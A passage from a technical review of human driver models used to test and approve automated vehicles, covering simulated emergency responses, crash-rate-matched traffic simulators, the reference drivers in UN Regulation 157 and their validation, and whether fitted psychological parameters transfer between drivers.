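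The simulated driver collided in 82.3% of medium incursions, compared with 86.4% for people, and the reasons for its collisions are easy to follow. It expects the oncoming car to return to its own lane, but its predictions of what could happen vary widely, so no swerve looks clearly safe. It brakes and makes small steering movements until it is too late to avoid the collision.

When the team let the model driver evaluate ten times as many plans, its collision rate fell to 51.6%. With 22 participants, the true human rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 95%. Since 51.6% is below that range, the experiment is large enough to favour the version that evaluates fewer plans. This is some of the most direct support for the bounded-rationality argument, because both versions had the same eyesight, beliefs and goals, and the one that evaluated more plans crashed less. It still crashed about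 half the time, so limited planning is only part of the explanation.

The team had adjusted the model by hand to match the first two emergencies, so its agreement with them is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would be. The third emergency came from a simulator study in Guelph, Canada, by Ziraldo and colleagues. A car turned right on a red light into the path of a participant who had a green light. In one version the car had been waiting at the stop line, and in the other it drove through without stopping. Each of the 52 participants went through three such events. Schumann and colleagues used only each person's first event, which left 26 responses per version.

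With its parameters unchanged, the simulated driver, like the human drivers, mostly avoided the car that had been waiting and often hit the one that did not stop. Its median reaction times were mostly within 0.2 s of the human medians. This is good evidence that the model can generalise. However, the team helped it by programming only the traffic rules that mattered in each emergency. For the intersection, they built in the expectation that other cars would yield. A model of general driving would need many such rules, which would vary between countries.

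### Removing one mechanism at a time

Schumann and colleagues also tested seven simpler versions of the model, each missing one mechanism:

| Mechanism removed | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Accumulation of surprise | The driver responded much too early, avoided every car that turned without stopping, and crashed in most shallow incursions |
| Random variation in the other car's predicted movements | The driver avoided every collision in the incursions and at the intersection |
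| Preference for rule-abiding futures | The driver avoided nearly every collision at the intersection, and crashed less in medium incursions but more in shallow ones |
| Looming | The driver braked earlier behind a distant car |
| Only the looming threshold | Almost the same as removing looming altogether |
| Time to move between pedals | Braking began 0.2 s earlier |
| Value of gaining information | Almost nothing changed |

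The crashes in shallow incursions show why reacting faster is not always safer. Without the accumulation of surprise, the driver braked to a stop before it was clear which way to steer. The stopped car could not steer out of the way, so the oncoming car hit it.

Trust in traffic rules usually serves people well by preventing needless braking, but it contributes to the simulated driver's crashes at the intersection. This trust counts as a human cause here because a modeller can change it and calculate the effect on the collision rate. For example, the model would predict earlier responses in a country where drivers often ignore red lights.

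These tests give little support for including the value of gaining information, which is central to active inference. In most results, the model behaved the same without this term. The team explains that drivers in these emergencies could do little to learn more about the other car, and reports that the term matters when something blocks the driver's view.

Removing a mechanism shows what the model's behaviour depends on, which may differ from what human behaviour depends on. The team adjusted 13 of the model's 26 main parameters by hand, and a simpler version might match people better if its parameters were readjusted. The rate at which surprise accumulates and the penalty for a collision matter far more than the other parameters. At the intersection and in the incursions, a slightly higher accumulation rate improved the match to reaction times but worsened the match to collisions. Researchers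 could test the mechanism directly in people by having one group of participants see several cars run red lights beforehand, then checking whether that group reacts earlier by the amount the model predicts.

### The drivers who never reacted

About 10% of the Canadian participants showed no noticeable reaction to the car that turned without stopping, and hit it. Schumann and colleagues suggest that these people may have been distracted. The simulated driver always watches the road, so it cannot reproduce their behavior.

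With 26 participants, 10% is only two or three people, but leaving them out could greatly affect a crash rate. In a medium incursion, attentive drivers usually crash anyway, so adding a few inattentive ones changes little. But if 10% of drivers don't react in an easy emergency that every attentive driver escapes, 10% crash, while the model predicts none. Easy emergencies are probably much more common than hard ones, so a model without inattention could miss a large share of real collisions. Records of real crashes are little help in deciding what proportion of drivers should be inattentive. Johnson and colleagues cite one study in which 32% of drivers made an evasive manoeuvre before the crash and another in which all of them did.

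The model's reaction times also vary less than human ones, because every simulated driver has the same parameters and surprise accumulates without random noise. Schumann and colleagues propose adding noise and differences between drivers. Distraction could be added too, since the earlier active inference model on which this one builds already represents a driver who looks at a phone. For now, the model reproduces typical failures better than it reproduces variability. This supports only part of the claim by Rahmani and colleagues, who list inattention first among the errors that theory-based methods can predict.

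All the human collisions came from simulators, where a crash has no physical consequences. The Leeds participants sat in front of a fixed screen that turned grey when they crashed. The other car followed a preset path in every emergency, and the simulated driver assumed that it would not respond. *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction*, by Schumann, Engström and colleagues, extends the model to two drivers who respond to each other.

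The model also does not predict how often people crash per mile. If $r_j$ is how often drivers meet emergency $j$, the crash rate is

$$\text{crashes per mile} = \sum_j r_j \, P(\text{collision}\mid j)$$

The experiments test only the second factor. If oncoming cars made a medium incursion once every 20 million miles, the model would predict 0.04 crashes per million miles from this cause. The researcher must get the 20 million figure from another source, such as recorded traffic.

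### A network with a human crash rate

Simulators fitted to recorded traffic estimate the overall crash rate, but an early comparison shows that getting it right is difficult. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) tested a vehicle controlled by the IDM and a lane-changing rule over about 1.2 million simulated miles. The vehicle had no accidents in the rule-based traffic of the SUMO simulator and 276 in traffic fitted to data. Human drivers would average about one crash over that distance and have about a 30% chance of none, so a result of zero would not be surprising for them. But SUMO's rules are designed to prevent accidents, so simulating more miles would not make its crash rate realistic.

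Yan and colleagues designed NeuralNDE (NDE stands for "naturalistic driving environment") to match the real crash rate. They used a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, which has the fourth-highest crash rate in the state. Roadside sensors recorded every vehicle's movements, and police reports covered all crashes from 2016 to 2020.

NeuralNDE has three main parts. A transformer predicts the next actions of up to 32 vehicles together, and learns from the recordings and from a second network that tries to tell simulated traffic from real traffic. By itself, the transformer reproduces normal driving but crashes far too often. A safety network, trained on physics and driving rules, therefore corrects dangerous movements. The last part is a conflict critic, which lets some dangerous movements through without correction. If every uncorrected conflict ends in a crash, then

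$$\text{crash rate} = \text{conflict rate} \times q$$

where $q$ is the probability that the critic lets a conflict through. Suppose the transformer alone would cause 50 conflicts per 10,000 km. To match the roundabout's real rate of 1.21 crashes per 10,000 km, $q$ would have to be 2.4%. In NeuralNDE itself, $q$ also depends on the vehicles' paths, so the team can match the mix of crash types as well.

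In about 15,000 hours of simulation, NeuralNDE produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, close to the real rate. This shows that the adjustment worked, but it is not a prediction, because the team chose the acceptance probabilities to match real crash statistics. The severity of the crashes and the pattern of near-misses are better evidence, because they also matched the real data closely and the team does not list them among its examples of fitted statistics. The team measured near-misses by how close vehicles came and how soon one entered a spot that another had just left. The simulator also reproduced how drivers yield, including the difference between those who wait for a large gap and those who push in, without any hand-written rules about driving styles.

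NeuralNDE is the best demonstration so far that a mainly data-driven simulator can reproduce the human crash rate. It counts against any claim that learned traffic must be too safe or too dangerous. However, it depends on hand-built parts and needs local crash records. Yan and colleagues also applied it to a German roundabout, but tested only normal driving there. They later joined a roundabout to a four-way junction and used SUMO traffic as the standard instead of real traffic.

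The simulated crashes happen about as often as human crashes, but not for the same reasons. In one simulated example, a car enters the roundabout without yielding and hits another, much as in a real crash caught on camera. The real driver may have looked the wrong way or misjudged the gap. The simulated driver crashed because the network generated a dangerous movement and the critic did not reject it. If more drivers started using phones at this roundabout and the real crash rate rose to 1.8 per 10,000 km, the simulated rate would stay at 1.25 until somebody collected new crash records and, in the invented example above, raised $q$ to 3.6%.

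### Collision rates of recent simulated agents

The agents at the top of the Waymo leaderboard use larger datasets and better training methods than NeuralNDE did, but the benchmark cannot show whether they crash at a human rate. A car going 25 mph travels 0.056 miles in eight seconds, so a human driver who crashes once per million miles would crash in about one in 18 million such paths. In the recordings that Cornelisse checked, which contain labelling errors, 4.2% of paths show a collision. That is about 750,000 times the human rate, so an agent could match the recordings perfectly and still crash far more often than people do.

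An agent that collided in one in 10,000 paths would seem very safe on this benchmark, yet it would crash 1,800 times as often as people. Yan and colleagues reported in 2023 that other simulators trained by imitation produced crashes much more often than real traffic does. Training methods have improved since then, and closed-loop fine-tuning probably removes many of these errors. But to show that an agent crashes as rarely as people do, its developers would have to simulate tens of millions of miles and compare the result with crash records, as Yan and colleagues did for one roundabout.

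### Learning from crash records

Another approach is to train on crashes directly. *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator called CRAG, which combines a large set of recordings of normal driving with a small set of human crashes. One network learns normal driving. A second, trained only on the crashes, compresses dangerous situations into a few numbers that capture how they differ.

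A simulation starts with normal driving. When the system detects a risk, it adjusts the first network until the cars' movements resemble a chosen type of situation from the crash data. This makes good use of scarce crash data, because the generator can learn ordinary steering and braking from the normal recordings and needs the crashes only to learn dangerous situations. A tester can also choose which type of danger to simulate.

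The crash network describes each moment by seven numbers: the other car's relative position (two), its relative heading (two), the difference in speed and the speeds of both cars. None of them records where the driver was looking or when the driver could first have seen the danger. If a driver brakes late because of a phone, the network's input shows only a short gap and a high closing speed, which fog or worn brakes could equally produce. The generator is also not designed to match realistic frequencies, since the tester controls the type of risk. Its crashes can resemble human crashes in how the cars move, but the method gives no reason to expect them to have the same causes or frequencies.

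### Simulated drivers with named errors

Some simulators include causes explicitly. *LLM-based Human-like Traffic Simulation for Self-driving Tests* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents HDSim, which distorts the input to an ordinary driving network. A language model writes a description of a driver, such as an aggressive or drunk one, and then writes code that alters the network's view from above. The code makes cars ahead appear further away than they are for the aggressive driver, and makes straight lane markings look curved for the drunk one. Aggression lasts for the whole simulation, tiredness and drunkenness change from time to time, and distraction occurs at random.

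Li and colleagues report that traffic of this kind revealed up to 68% more failures in the driving systems they tested, which makes it useful for finding faults. HDSim's premise that errors begin with perception also agrees with research on looming and glances. But HDSim assigns these conditions to drivers without fitting them to how often real people drive tired or drunk. A language model sets the size of each distortion using hand-written examples, so a simulated drunk driver may not err as a real one does. NeuralNDE, by contrast, matches human frequencies but does not name the causes of errors.

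A group at the University of Michigan, including some of NeuralNDE's developers, has tried to combine the two. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) starts with the IDM and a lane-changing model, neither of which can produce realistic crashes alone. It then gives simulated drivers small probabilities of making human errors, chosen so that the rate, types and locations of simulated crashes match five years of Michigan crash records. Its successor, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), weights named errors by how often studies of crash causes had found them, then fits them to the frequencies of crash types.

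Because crashes are rare, the 2025 simulator also multiplies the probability of each predicted type of collision by 3,000 during testing, then corrects for this when it calculates the crash rate. If the true rate is one crash per million miles, a tester would see one about every 330 miles, and each would count as 1/3,000 of a crash. This method, called importance sampling, saves a great deal of computing, but it cannot make up for missing crash data, because any mistake in the original probabilities carries through to the corrected rate.

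Crash frequencies alone also don't show how common each error is. Suppose a town has ten rear-end crashes a year, some caused by phones and the rest by following too closely. A simulator that produces eight phone crashes and two from close following fits the total as well as one that produces two phone crashes and eight from close following. If a new law halved phone use, and phone crashes with it, the first simulator would predict six crashes and the second nine. Crash-causation studies help modellers choose between them, so the 2026 simulator is more likely to reproduce the human causes of crashes than one fitted to totals alone. That advantage still depends on the accuracy of those studies, in which investigators usually have to infer after the crash what the driver saw and did.

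### When the causes matter

Realistic frequencies may not be enough for a test, even on familiar roads with the same human drivers, because people may behave differently around an automated vehicle, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. The real crashes behind NeuralNDE were almost certainly between cars with human drivers.

In the earlier example of two cars 25 m apart at 25 m/s, the driver behind had 1.5 s to start braking. If the car in front is an automated vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 6 m/s², that driver has only 1.0 s. A model with realistic glances and response times can calculate how many more drivers would brake too late. A simulator that turns a fixed share of conflicts into crashes uses a share learned from how people brake, which may no longer be right when the car in front is automated.

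## Driver models as the human standard in vehicle approval

No automated vehicle can avoid every collision, because another car can always cut in too close for it to brake in time. Regulators therefore have to decide which collisions a vehicle should have avoided, and the usual standard is whether a good human driver could have avoided them. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, defines that standard using two simulated drivers. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it.

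Both simulated drivers are simple theory-based models, which split a driver's response into steps such as noticing a risk and starting to brake. Because they help determine which vehicles go on sale, errors in them matter more than errors in a research model.

### The two drivers in Regulation 157

UNECE, the UN Economic Commission for Europe, sets out the models in Annex 3 of the regulation. They cover three emergencies: a car cuts in from the next lane, the car ahead changes lane and reveals an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. Engineers simulate each emergency with a model of a "competent and careful" driver. If the simulated driver avoids a collision, the collision counts as preventable and the automated vehicle must avoid it too. If the simulated driver crashes, the rule does not require the vehicle to do better, although UNECE expects some vehicles to.

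The annex calls the models "performance model 1" and "performance model 2". Performance model 1 responds when fixed limits are crossed, so "threshold model" is a clearer name. In a cut-in, the modelled driver ignores the other car while its centre stays within 0.375 m of the middle of its lane. Once the car moves beyond that, the driver takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking. The driver brakes only if a collision is less than 2 s away at the current closing speed.

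When the car ahead brakes, the 0.4 s starts only once its deceleration exceeds 5 m/s². If this threshold is taken literally, a car ahead that brakes steadily at 4.9 m/s² never alerts the modelled driver. Neither of the regulation's models includes looming.

Performance model 2 is known as the Fuzzy Safety Model, after a kind of logic that works with degrees of truth. This driver looks ahead. In a cut-in, the driver sees a possible collision if

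$$\frac{d_{\text{lat}}}{u_{\text{lat}}} < \frac{d_{\text{lon}} + l_1 + l_2}{\Delta u} + 0.1$$

The left side is the time until the other car reaches the driver's path, calculated as its sideways distance $d_{\text{lat}}$ divided by its sideways speed $u_{\text{lat}}$. The right side is the time the driver needs to pass the other car completely, plus 0.1 s. The gap between the cars is $d_{\text{lon}}$, their lengths are $l_1$ and $l_2$, and the closing speed is $\Delta u$.

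The fuzzy model then gives the gap two scores between 0 and 1. The proactive score $P$ rises as the gap becomes too short to stop comfortably if the other car brakes hard. The critical score $C$ rises later, when the gap is becoming too short even if the other car keeps its speed. The driver's braking, in m/s², is

$$b = \begin{cases} 4P & C = 0\\ 4 + 2C & C > 0\end{cases}$$

| | Threshold model | Fuzzy model |
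|---|---|---|
| What alerts the driver to a cut-in | The other car's centre is over 0.375 m from the middle of its lane | The two paths could meet and the gap is too short |
| Delay before braking | 0.4 s + 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Hardest braking | 7.6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Build-up of braking | 12.65 m/s² per second | 12.65 m/s² per second |
| Steering | None | None |

### One cut-in, two verdicts

Suppose the driver is going 16 m/s (58 km/h) and a car in the next lane is going 8 m/s. That car starts from the middle of its lane and moves across at 1 m/s. When its centre passes the 0.375 m limit, it is 14 m ahead, so a collision is 1.75 s away. The threshold model then responds as follows:

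| Time since the car passed the limit | Event | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The 0.4 s of risk perception begins | 14.0 m |
| 0.4 s | The driver has perceived the risk | 10.8 m |
| 1.15 s | Braking begins | 4.8 m |
| 1.75 s | Braking reaches 7.6 m/s² | 0.5 m |
| 1.83 s | Collision at about 5 m/s | 0 m |

From the start of braking, the driver needs 6.5 m to match the other car's speed but has only 4.8 m, so the cut-in counts as unpreventable. A driver who started braking half a second earlier would have had 8.8 m and avoided the collision with 2.3 m to spare.

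The driver in the fuzzy model avoids it too. If each car is 4.5 m long and there is 1.7 m between their sides, their paths could meet as soon as the other car moves sideways. The gap at that moment is 17 m, and the driver starts braking 0.75 s later with 11 m left. Even if the driver never brakes harder than a comfortable 4 m/s², 9.3 m of that is enough.

The same cut-in is unpreventable under one model and preventable under the other. The annex allows engineers to take guidance from both and states no preference between them.

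### Testing the models on real near-crashes

The regulation had been in force for four years when Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, compared both models with people in real emergencies. They knew of only one earlier assessment, which had used ordinary traffic on German motorways.

The team used 38 near-crashes from the SHRP 2 study in which a slower car cut in and the driver behind braked. They started with 685 events and had the resources to review 209. They left out events in which the driver steered instead of braking, because neither model can steer. They also left out events in which distraction contributed, because a careful driver should be watching the road.

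They then ran counterfactual simulations, which replay a real event with one thing changed:

1. They reconstructed the other car's path from the video, frame by frame.
2. They found the moment when the human driver began to slow down, and removed the slowing by keeping the car at its speed from then on.
3. They let each model take over the car when it called for braking, while the other car followed its original path.
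4. They compared when the model and the person had responded, and checked for a collision.

With no response at all, 24 of the 38 events ended in a collision. The models gave these results:

| | Human drivers | Threshold model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events with a response | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Typical (median) timing | – | 0.5 s later than the human | 0.7 s earlier than the human |
| Collisions | 0 | 3 | 0 |
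| Other car's median position when the driver responded | 0.23 m short of the lane marking | 0.24 m over it | 0.30 m short of it |

The threshold model responded later than the human in 27 of its 34 events. In its three collisions, the other car was moving sideways relatively fast. The model's 1.15 s delay stays the same however quickly the other car cuts in. The fuzzy model responded more than 2 s before the human in five events, and once braked for a car two lanes away.

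Olleja and colleagues conclude that the threshold model is neither competent nor careful, and that the fuzzy model may be too careful. The evidence for their first conclusion is stronger. Drivers who anticipate a cut-in and ease off early seldom have a near-crash, so this sample probably contains fewer of them than ordinary traffic does. A model of a careful driver should therefore respond earlier than the sampled drivers, but the threshold model usually responded later.

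For the same reason, reacting earlier than these drivers does not show that the fuzzy model is too careful. Its false alarms in the earlier motorway study are better evidence, because it often braked for cars that never left their lanes.

The number of collisions is less informative than the timing. The sample held only near-crashes, in which the human drivers had avoided colliding, so the comparison could only favour them. With only 24 events, three collisions are also consistent with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 32%. The half-second delay may be slightly exaggerated, because the team counted a human response from a deceleration of 0.2 m/s², which a driver can produce by lifting off the accelerator before braking.

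A reference driver who brakes too late makes the rule too lenient, because collisions that people would avoid count as unpreventable, and one who brakes too early makes it too strict. Suppose a car in the next lane drifts slightly within its lane and cuts in abruptly two seconds later. The fuzzy model may have slowed for the drift, so it avoids a collision that a careful person could not. The automated vehicle then has to do better than a careful person. Regulators may want such a standard, but they should choose it openly, not adopt it by accident because a model was described as human.

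### Parameters that only look psychological

The threshold model includes a 0.4 s "risk perception time", and its diagram shows perception, decision and reaction in order. Renaming this parameter "delay A" would not change any of the model's predictions. The name describes what the delay is meant to represent, but only measurements could show that people take 0.4 s to perceive a risk. According to Olleja and colleagues, the regulation gives no source for its values. A safety framework from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association, whose members make the vehicles that the rule covers, provides some background.

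A fixed delay also conflicts with research that was available before the regulation. In 2016, Markkula, who co-wrote the test, had shown that response times in rear-end emergencies depend on urgency. The threshold model is therefore based on a theory that the evidence had already contradicted.

This weakens Rahmani and colleagues' argument that psychological meaning gives theory-based models an advantage. Psychological meaning can be an advantage only if the parameter behaves like the human quantity it is named after. Evidence accumulation passes a version of this test because it predicts how response times change with the strength of the evidence, whereas the threshold model fails because it predicts no change.

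The faults of such a simple model are easy to find. *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (Olleja, 2026) describes an alternative rule that counts a lane change as started once a car moves sideways at 0.15 m/s. In the worked example, this rule would let the threshold model brake at least a quarter of a second sooner and just avoid the collision. It would also cause false alarms, since cars that were keeping their lane moved sideways faster than 0.17 m/s about 10% of the time.

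### Reference drivers fitted to people

Waymo built its reference driver, NIEON, from human data. The name stands for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict", so this driver is always sober and watching the road. Engström and three colleagues at Waymo published the model of its response timing in 2024. They treat a response as a change of belief. For example, a driver expects the car in the next lane to stay there and is surprised by each sign that it won't. The driver responds when the old expectation is no longer reasonable.

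An abrupt swerve makes the situation clear almost at once, while a slow drift is more ambiguous. The team fitted the model to crashes and near-crashes from SHRP 2 and found that people respond later when the evidence takes longer to build up. The threshold model lacks this dependence, and Olleja and colleagues recommend considering Waymo's approach for future benchmarks. A weakness of Waymo's approach is that the fitted version relies on people watching the recordings to judge when the surprising evidence began. Waymo's newer reference driver, ReD, calculates surprise instead.

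In simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes from Arizona that Waymo reported in 2022, NIEON avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's own driving software avoided 75%. If NIEON braked half a second too late, the software's lead would look larger than it is.

BMW's Stochastic Cognitive Model simulates a range of drivers who differ at random in characteristics such as preferred speed. Each simulated driver looks at the road and mirrors in turn, and keeps a mental picture of nearby cars that goes out of date while the driver looks elsewhere. Fries and colleagues at BMW introduced the model in 2022 and published a comparison with human behaviour in critical highway situations in 2023. BMW also released the code through the open-source project openPASS, so other researchers can test the model on events that BMW did not choose.

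Olleja explains that a model of one skilled driver can support a pass or fail decision, such as the one in Regulation 157, while a model of the range of drivers in the population can estimate how many crashes and injuries a system would prevent. A system can outperform the population more easily than the skilled driver, because the population includes people who drive badly.

Waymo and BMW both have a commercial interest in these models, since a slower reference driver makes a company's own vehicle look safer. Fitting a model to human data only limits this problem, because the company still chooses which drivers and events to use. Carmakers also helped to fund the project behind the study by Olleja and colleagues, and Volvo Cars paid for part of Markkula's work. However, the study's main finding, that the threshold model is too lenient, is not one that a carmaker would obviously want.

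### The rules in late 2026

Regulation 157 still applies, and European countries require it for cars with automated lane keeping. Newer rules keep the human standard but no longer tie it to a particular model.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a system must at least match a competent human driver, and that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. Session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explain that the rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on monitoring vehicles once they are on the road and on the manufacturer's safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe.

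The rules come as a global technical regulation and as UN Regulation 185, which is not yet in force. According to the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), Regulation 185 will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July 2026, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027.

Separate guidance is to cover how a manufacturer should show that its system matches a competent and careful driver. Under a proposed text for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, that driver is a general concept, and manufacturers would be asked to explain how they apply it. They could use a reference driver, a description of good driving behaviour, or both, with no approach presumed better. The guidance was still on the working group's agenda in October (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

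The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), since amended, sets separate EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles. According to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the aim is for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government proposed ten principles, and its consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The UK government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles* (2026), includes a section on identifying careful and competent behaviours.

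This flexibility avoids writing another faulty model into law. But if each company can supply its own reference driver, approval authorities will have to judge whether that driver is realistic, and will need tests like the one Olleja and colleagues carried out. A company could also try several reference drivers and present the one its vehicle beats most easily, unless the authority asks to see the others.

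### Why a learned driver is hard to write into a rule

Anyone with a spreadsheet can repeat the cut-in calculation above. A manufacturer whose vehicle fails can see exactly what the rule required, and critics can identify the number they think is wrong. The European Commission's researchers have also published code for the fuzzy model, so everyone can apply it in the same way.

Regulators could publish a neural network too, and it would give the same answer on every computer if they fixed the version and the inputs. But its answers would be hard to explain. Suppose a network with seven million parameters avoids a crash in one cut-in but crashes in another where the gap is 20 cm longer. The manufacturer would want to know whether careful drivers would do the same or the network has a fault, and nobody could tell by reading the parameters. Retraining the network would also change the legal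 standard in ways that are hard to list in advance.

Using a learned driver model as the standard also requires someone to decide which recordings show competent and careful driving, because a network trained on ordinary traffic imitates ordinary drivers, including those who follow too closely. The equivalent decision in the threshold model is visible in a table of values, but others may be unable to check the choice of recordings, since the dataset may belong to a company and privacy law may prevent them from seeing it.

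These are good reasons for a regulator to prefer a model that people can inspect, but they concern governance, not accuracy. The threshold model could be inspected from the start and still responded too late. A network might predict more accurately than either model in Annex 3 when careful drivers brake, even if it is hard to explain. Researchers could test this by running it on the same 38 near-crashes.

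Regulators could also show manufacturers what a network requires of a vehicle without having to explain how the network works. Annex 3 already includes charts of simulated cut-ins, which show the combinations of speed and distance that a vehicle must handle. A regulator could produce similar charts with a learned driver model, have experts check them for implausible results, and make them the legal standard. However, the charts could cover only situations that a few measurements can describe.

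## Do psychological parameters carry over between populations and situations?

Both simulated drivers in UN Regulation 157 need 0.75 s to start braking after they recognise a danger, wherever the car is sold. Rahmani and colleagues make a more modest claim for theory-based models. Reaction time and risk tolerance may differ between groups of people, but because these values have a psychological or physical meaning, a modeller can adjust them and keep the rest of the model. In symbols, the hope is that behaviour $y$ in situation $x$ follows

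$$y \sim f(x;\ \theta,\ \phi_j)$$

where $f$ is the structure of the model, $\theta$ stands for the values that everybody shares, and $\phi_j$ for the few that the modeller refits for group $j$, such as a threshold, a delay or a weight on risk.

A model might have to transfer between people, countries or tasks (say, from braking behind a car to turning across its path), or from a driving simulator to the road. Any of these transfers fails if the refitted model cannot predict new behaviour, because the equation itself then has to change. It also fails if nearly every value needs refitting, because the model is then little more than a curve fitted to local data. If a fitted value disagrees with a direct measurement of the quantity it is named after, the model may still predict well, but nobody can adapt it by measuring people.

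### From one driver to another

*Modeling car-following behavior on urban expressways in Shanghai* provides the clearest evidence on differences between people. It fitted the IDM separately to 42 drivers, using about 16 minutes of driving from each, and tested each fit on other stretches driven by the same person. The simulated gap was off by 19%, no worse than on the stretches used for fitting. Simulating each driver with someone else's values raised the error to 31% and produced five collisions, compared with none when the driver's own values were used.

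One equation can therefore work for all 42 drivers if each has their own values, which take only a quarter of an hour of driving to estimate. But the team refitted all six values in the equation, so the result does not show that refitting only a few would be enough.

Evidence accumulation models have had less testing of this kind. Of the 28 publications that Bontje and colleagues reviewed, 14 fit a single set of parameter values to all participants together, which may not describe any individual. For example, if half the participants respond after 0.8 s and half after 1.6 s, a model of the average person responds after 1.2 s. Zgonnikov and colleagues fitted each driver separately, and their left-turn model explained large differences between people in both choices and response times.

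In laboratory tasks, the psychologist Roger Ratcliff and colleagues have traced much of older people's slowness to a higher threshold and to slower seeing and moving, and the effect of lost sleep largely to a lower drift. In the accumulation model described earlier, with a threshold of 1, a drift of 1 and noise of 0.5, raising the threshold by 20% lengthens the mean response from 1.0 s to 1.2 s, and so does lowering the drift by a sixth. But the share of responses later than 2 s rises from 5% to 8% with the higher threshold and to 11% with the lower drift. A modeller therefore cannot predict how often a group will respond very late from its average slowdown alone.

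Those laboratory findings do not yet amount to a model of older or tired drivers. Ratcliff and colleagues have also run driving-simulator studies, but Bontje and colleagues excluded several from their review because the studies linked the model's parameters to the person or the task, not to the traffic. The review lists no test in which a model fitted to one age group, or to experienced drivers, predicts another group. The closest to a test of impairment is a 2026 experiment by Ma and colleagues, in which pedestrians decided when to cross while under extra mental load. The best explanation was that the load weakened their response to the evidence, and recordings of brain activity supported this. A change in one meaningful parameter explained the behaviour, as hoped, but so far only in a single experiment.

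### The same driver at another moment

The same driver's behavior also varies. *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data* used recordings of three drivers on a street in Stuttgart, each lasting four to seven minutes. One driver stopped at three red lights and left gaps of 1.39, 1.42 and 1.64 m to the car ahead. A model with one standstill gap can't match all three, and even the best single value would be about 8% off.

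In Stuttgart, the IDM's errors were between 13% and 26% with each driver's own parameter values and between 27% and 41% with another driver's. Each person drove only once, so the increase could reflect differences between the people or between the drives. The Shanghai data can separate the two, because a driver's values still worked on other stretches by the same driver. So a driver's behavior varies from one stretch to another, but not enough to obscure the differences between drivers.

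An average over a driver's moods can also be a value the driver never uses. Suppose someone follows at a time gap of 1 s when in a hurry and 2 s when relaxed. At 25 m/s those are gaps of 25 m and 50 m, and a single fitted value would put the car somewhere between, where it seldom is. Zhang, Wu and Sun (2025), in *Markov Regime-Switching Intelligent Driver Model for Interpretable Car-Following Behavior*, let the driver switch between several sets of IDM values:

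$$a_t \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\text{IDM}(x_t;\theta_{z_t}),\ \sigma_{z_t}^2\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the acceleration at time $t$, $x_t$ contains the speed, gap and closing speed, and $z_t$ is the driver's current regime, such as accelerating hard or following steadily. Each regime has its own parameter values $\theta$ and noise level $\sigma$. A second hidden variable tracks the surrounding traffic, so that the model can separate changes in the driver from changes in the traffic. Applied to 100 pairs of vehicles on German highways, the model produced interpretable regimes.

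The extra realism weakens the case that the parameters transfer easily. With four regimes and five parameters in each, a new population requires refitting 20 parameters, plus the probabilities of switching between regimes. The team also derived the regimes by grouping movements statistically and named them afterwards, and nobody measured whether drivers in the "aggressive" regime felt aggressive.

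Other calibration studies assume that a driver's parameters stay constant, without testing whether they do. Zhang, Wang and Sun (2023), in *Calibrating Car-Following Models via Bayesian Dynamic Regression*, for example, hold each driver's style constant within a recording and treat departures from the IDM as errors that carry on from one moment to the next. They conclude that the last ten seconds of driving help to predict the next action. Because this finding is about persistence over seconds, it does not show whether a person drives the same way on Monday morning and Friday night.

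### What a fitted value stands for

Before comparing parameter values between groups, a modeller needs to know that the data can determine them. Many driver models lack this property, called identifiability.

Wei and colleagues give an example from their active inference model of car-following. One driver likes a short gap. Another would prefer a longer one but expects the gap to grow by itself in the next few seconds. Neither brakes, so their recorded accelerations look the same, and fitting the model to them cannot separate preference from belief. Potentially infinitely many combinations of the two fit equally well. The difference matters for safety because, if a queue comes into view ahead, the second driver no longer expects the gap to grow and eases off, while the first is still content with the short gap and does not.

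Their remedy is a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before looking at the drivers' actions. In simplified form, they choose the values that maximise

$$\sum_t \Big[\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid b_t) + \lambda \log P_\theta(o_t\mid h_{t-1},a_{t-1})\Big]$$

The first term rewards values under which the driver's actual action $a_t$ was likely, given the driver's beliefs $b_t$. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, rewards beliefs that correctly predict the driver's next observation $o_t$ from the history $h_{t-1}$ and the previous action. If gaps in the recordings seldom grew by themselves, this prior favours the explanation that the driver likes short gaps.

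The prior makes the fitted model more sensible by assuming that drivers' expectations are mostly right. But in the SHRP 2 crashes, drivers looked away because they wrongly expected the car ahead to keep going. The prior cannot be used to find out how often a population holds such false expectations, because it biases the fitted model against them.

Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model*, show how much a prior can decide. They fitted the IDM to 20 drivers on German highways, half of them in trucks, using recordings of close following and stop-and-go traffic. Nobody in these recordings had an open road, so the data contain almost no information about the speed they would have liked. The team fitted four versions of the model to the same recording of one car driver:

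| How the model treats other drivers and errors | Desired speed | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from the other drivers, independent errors | 29.6 m/s | 2.83 s |
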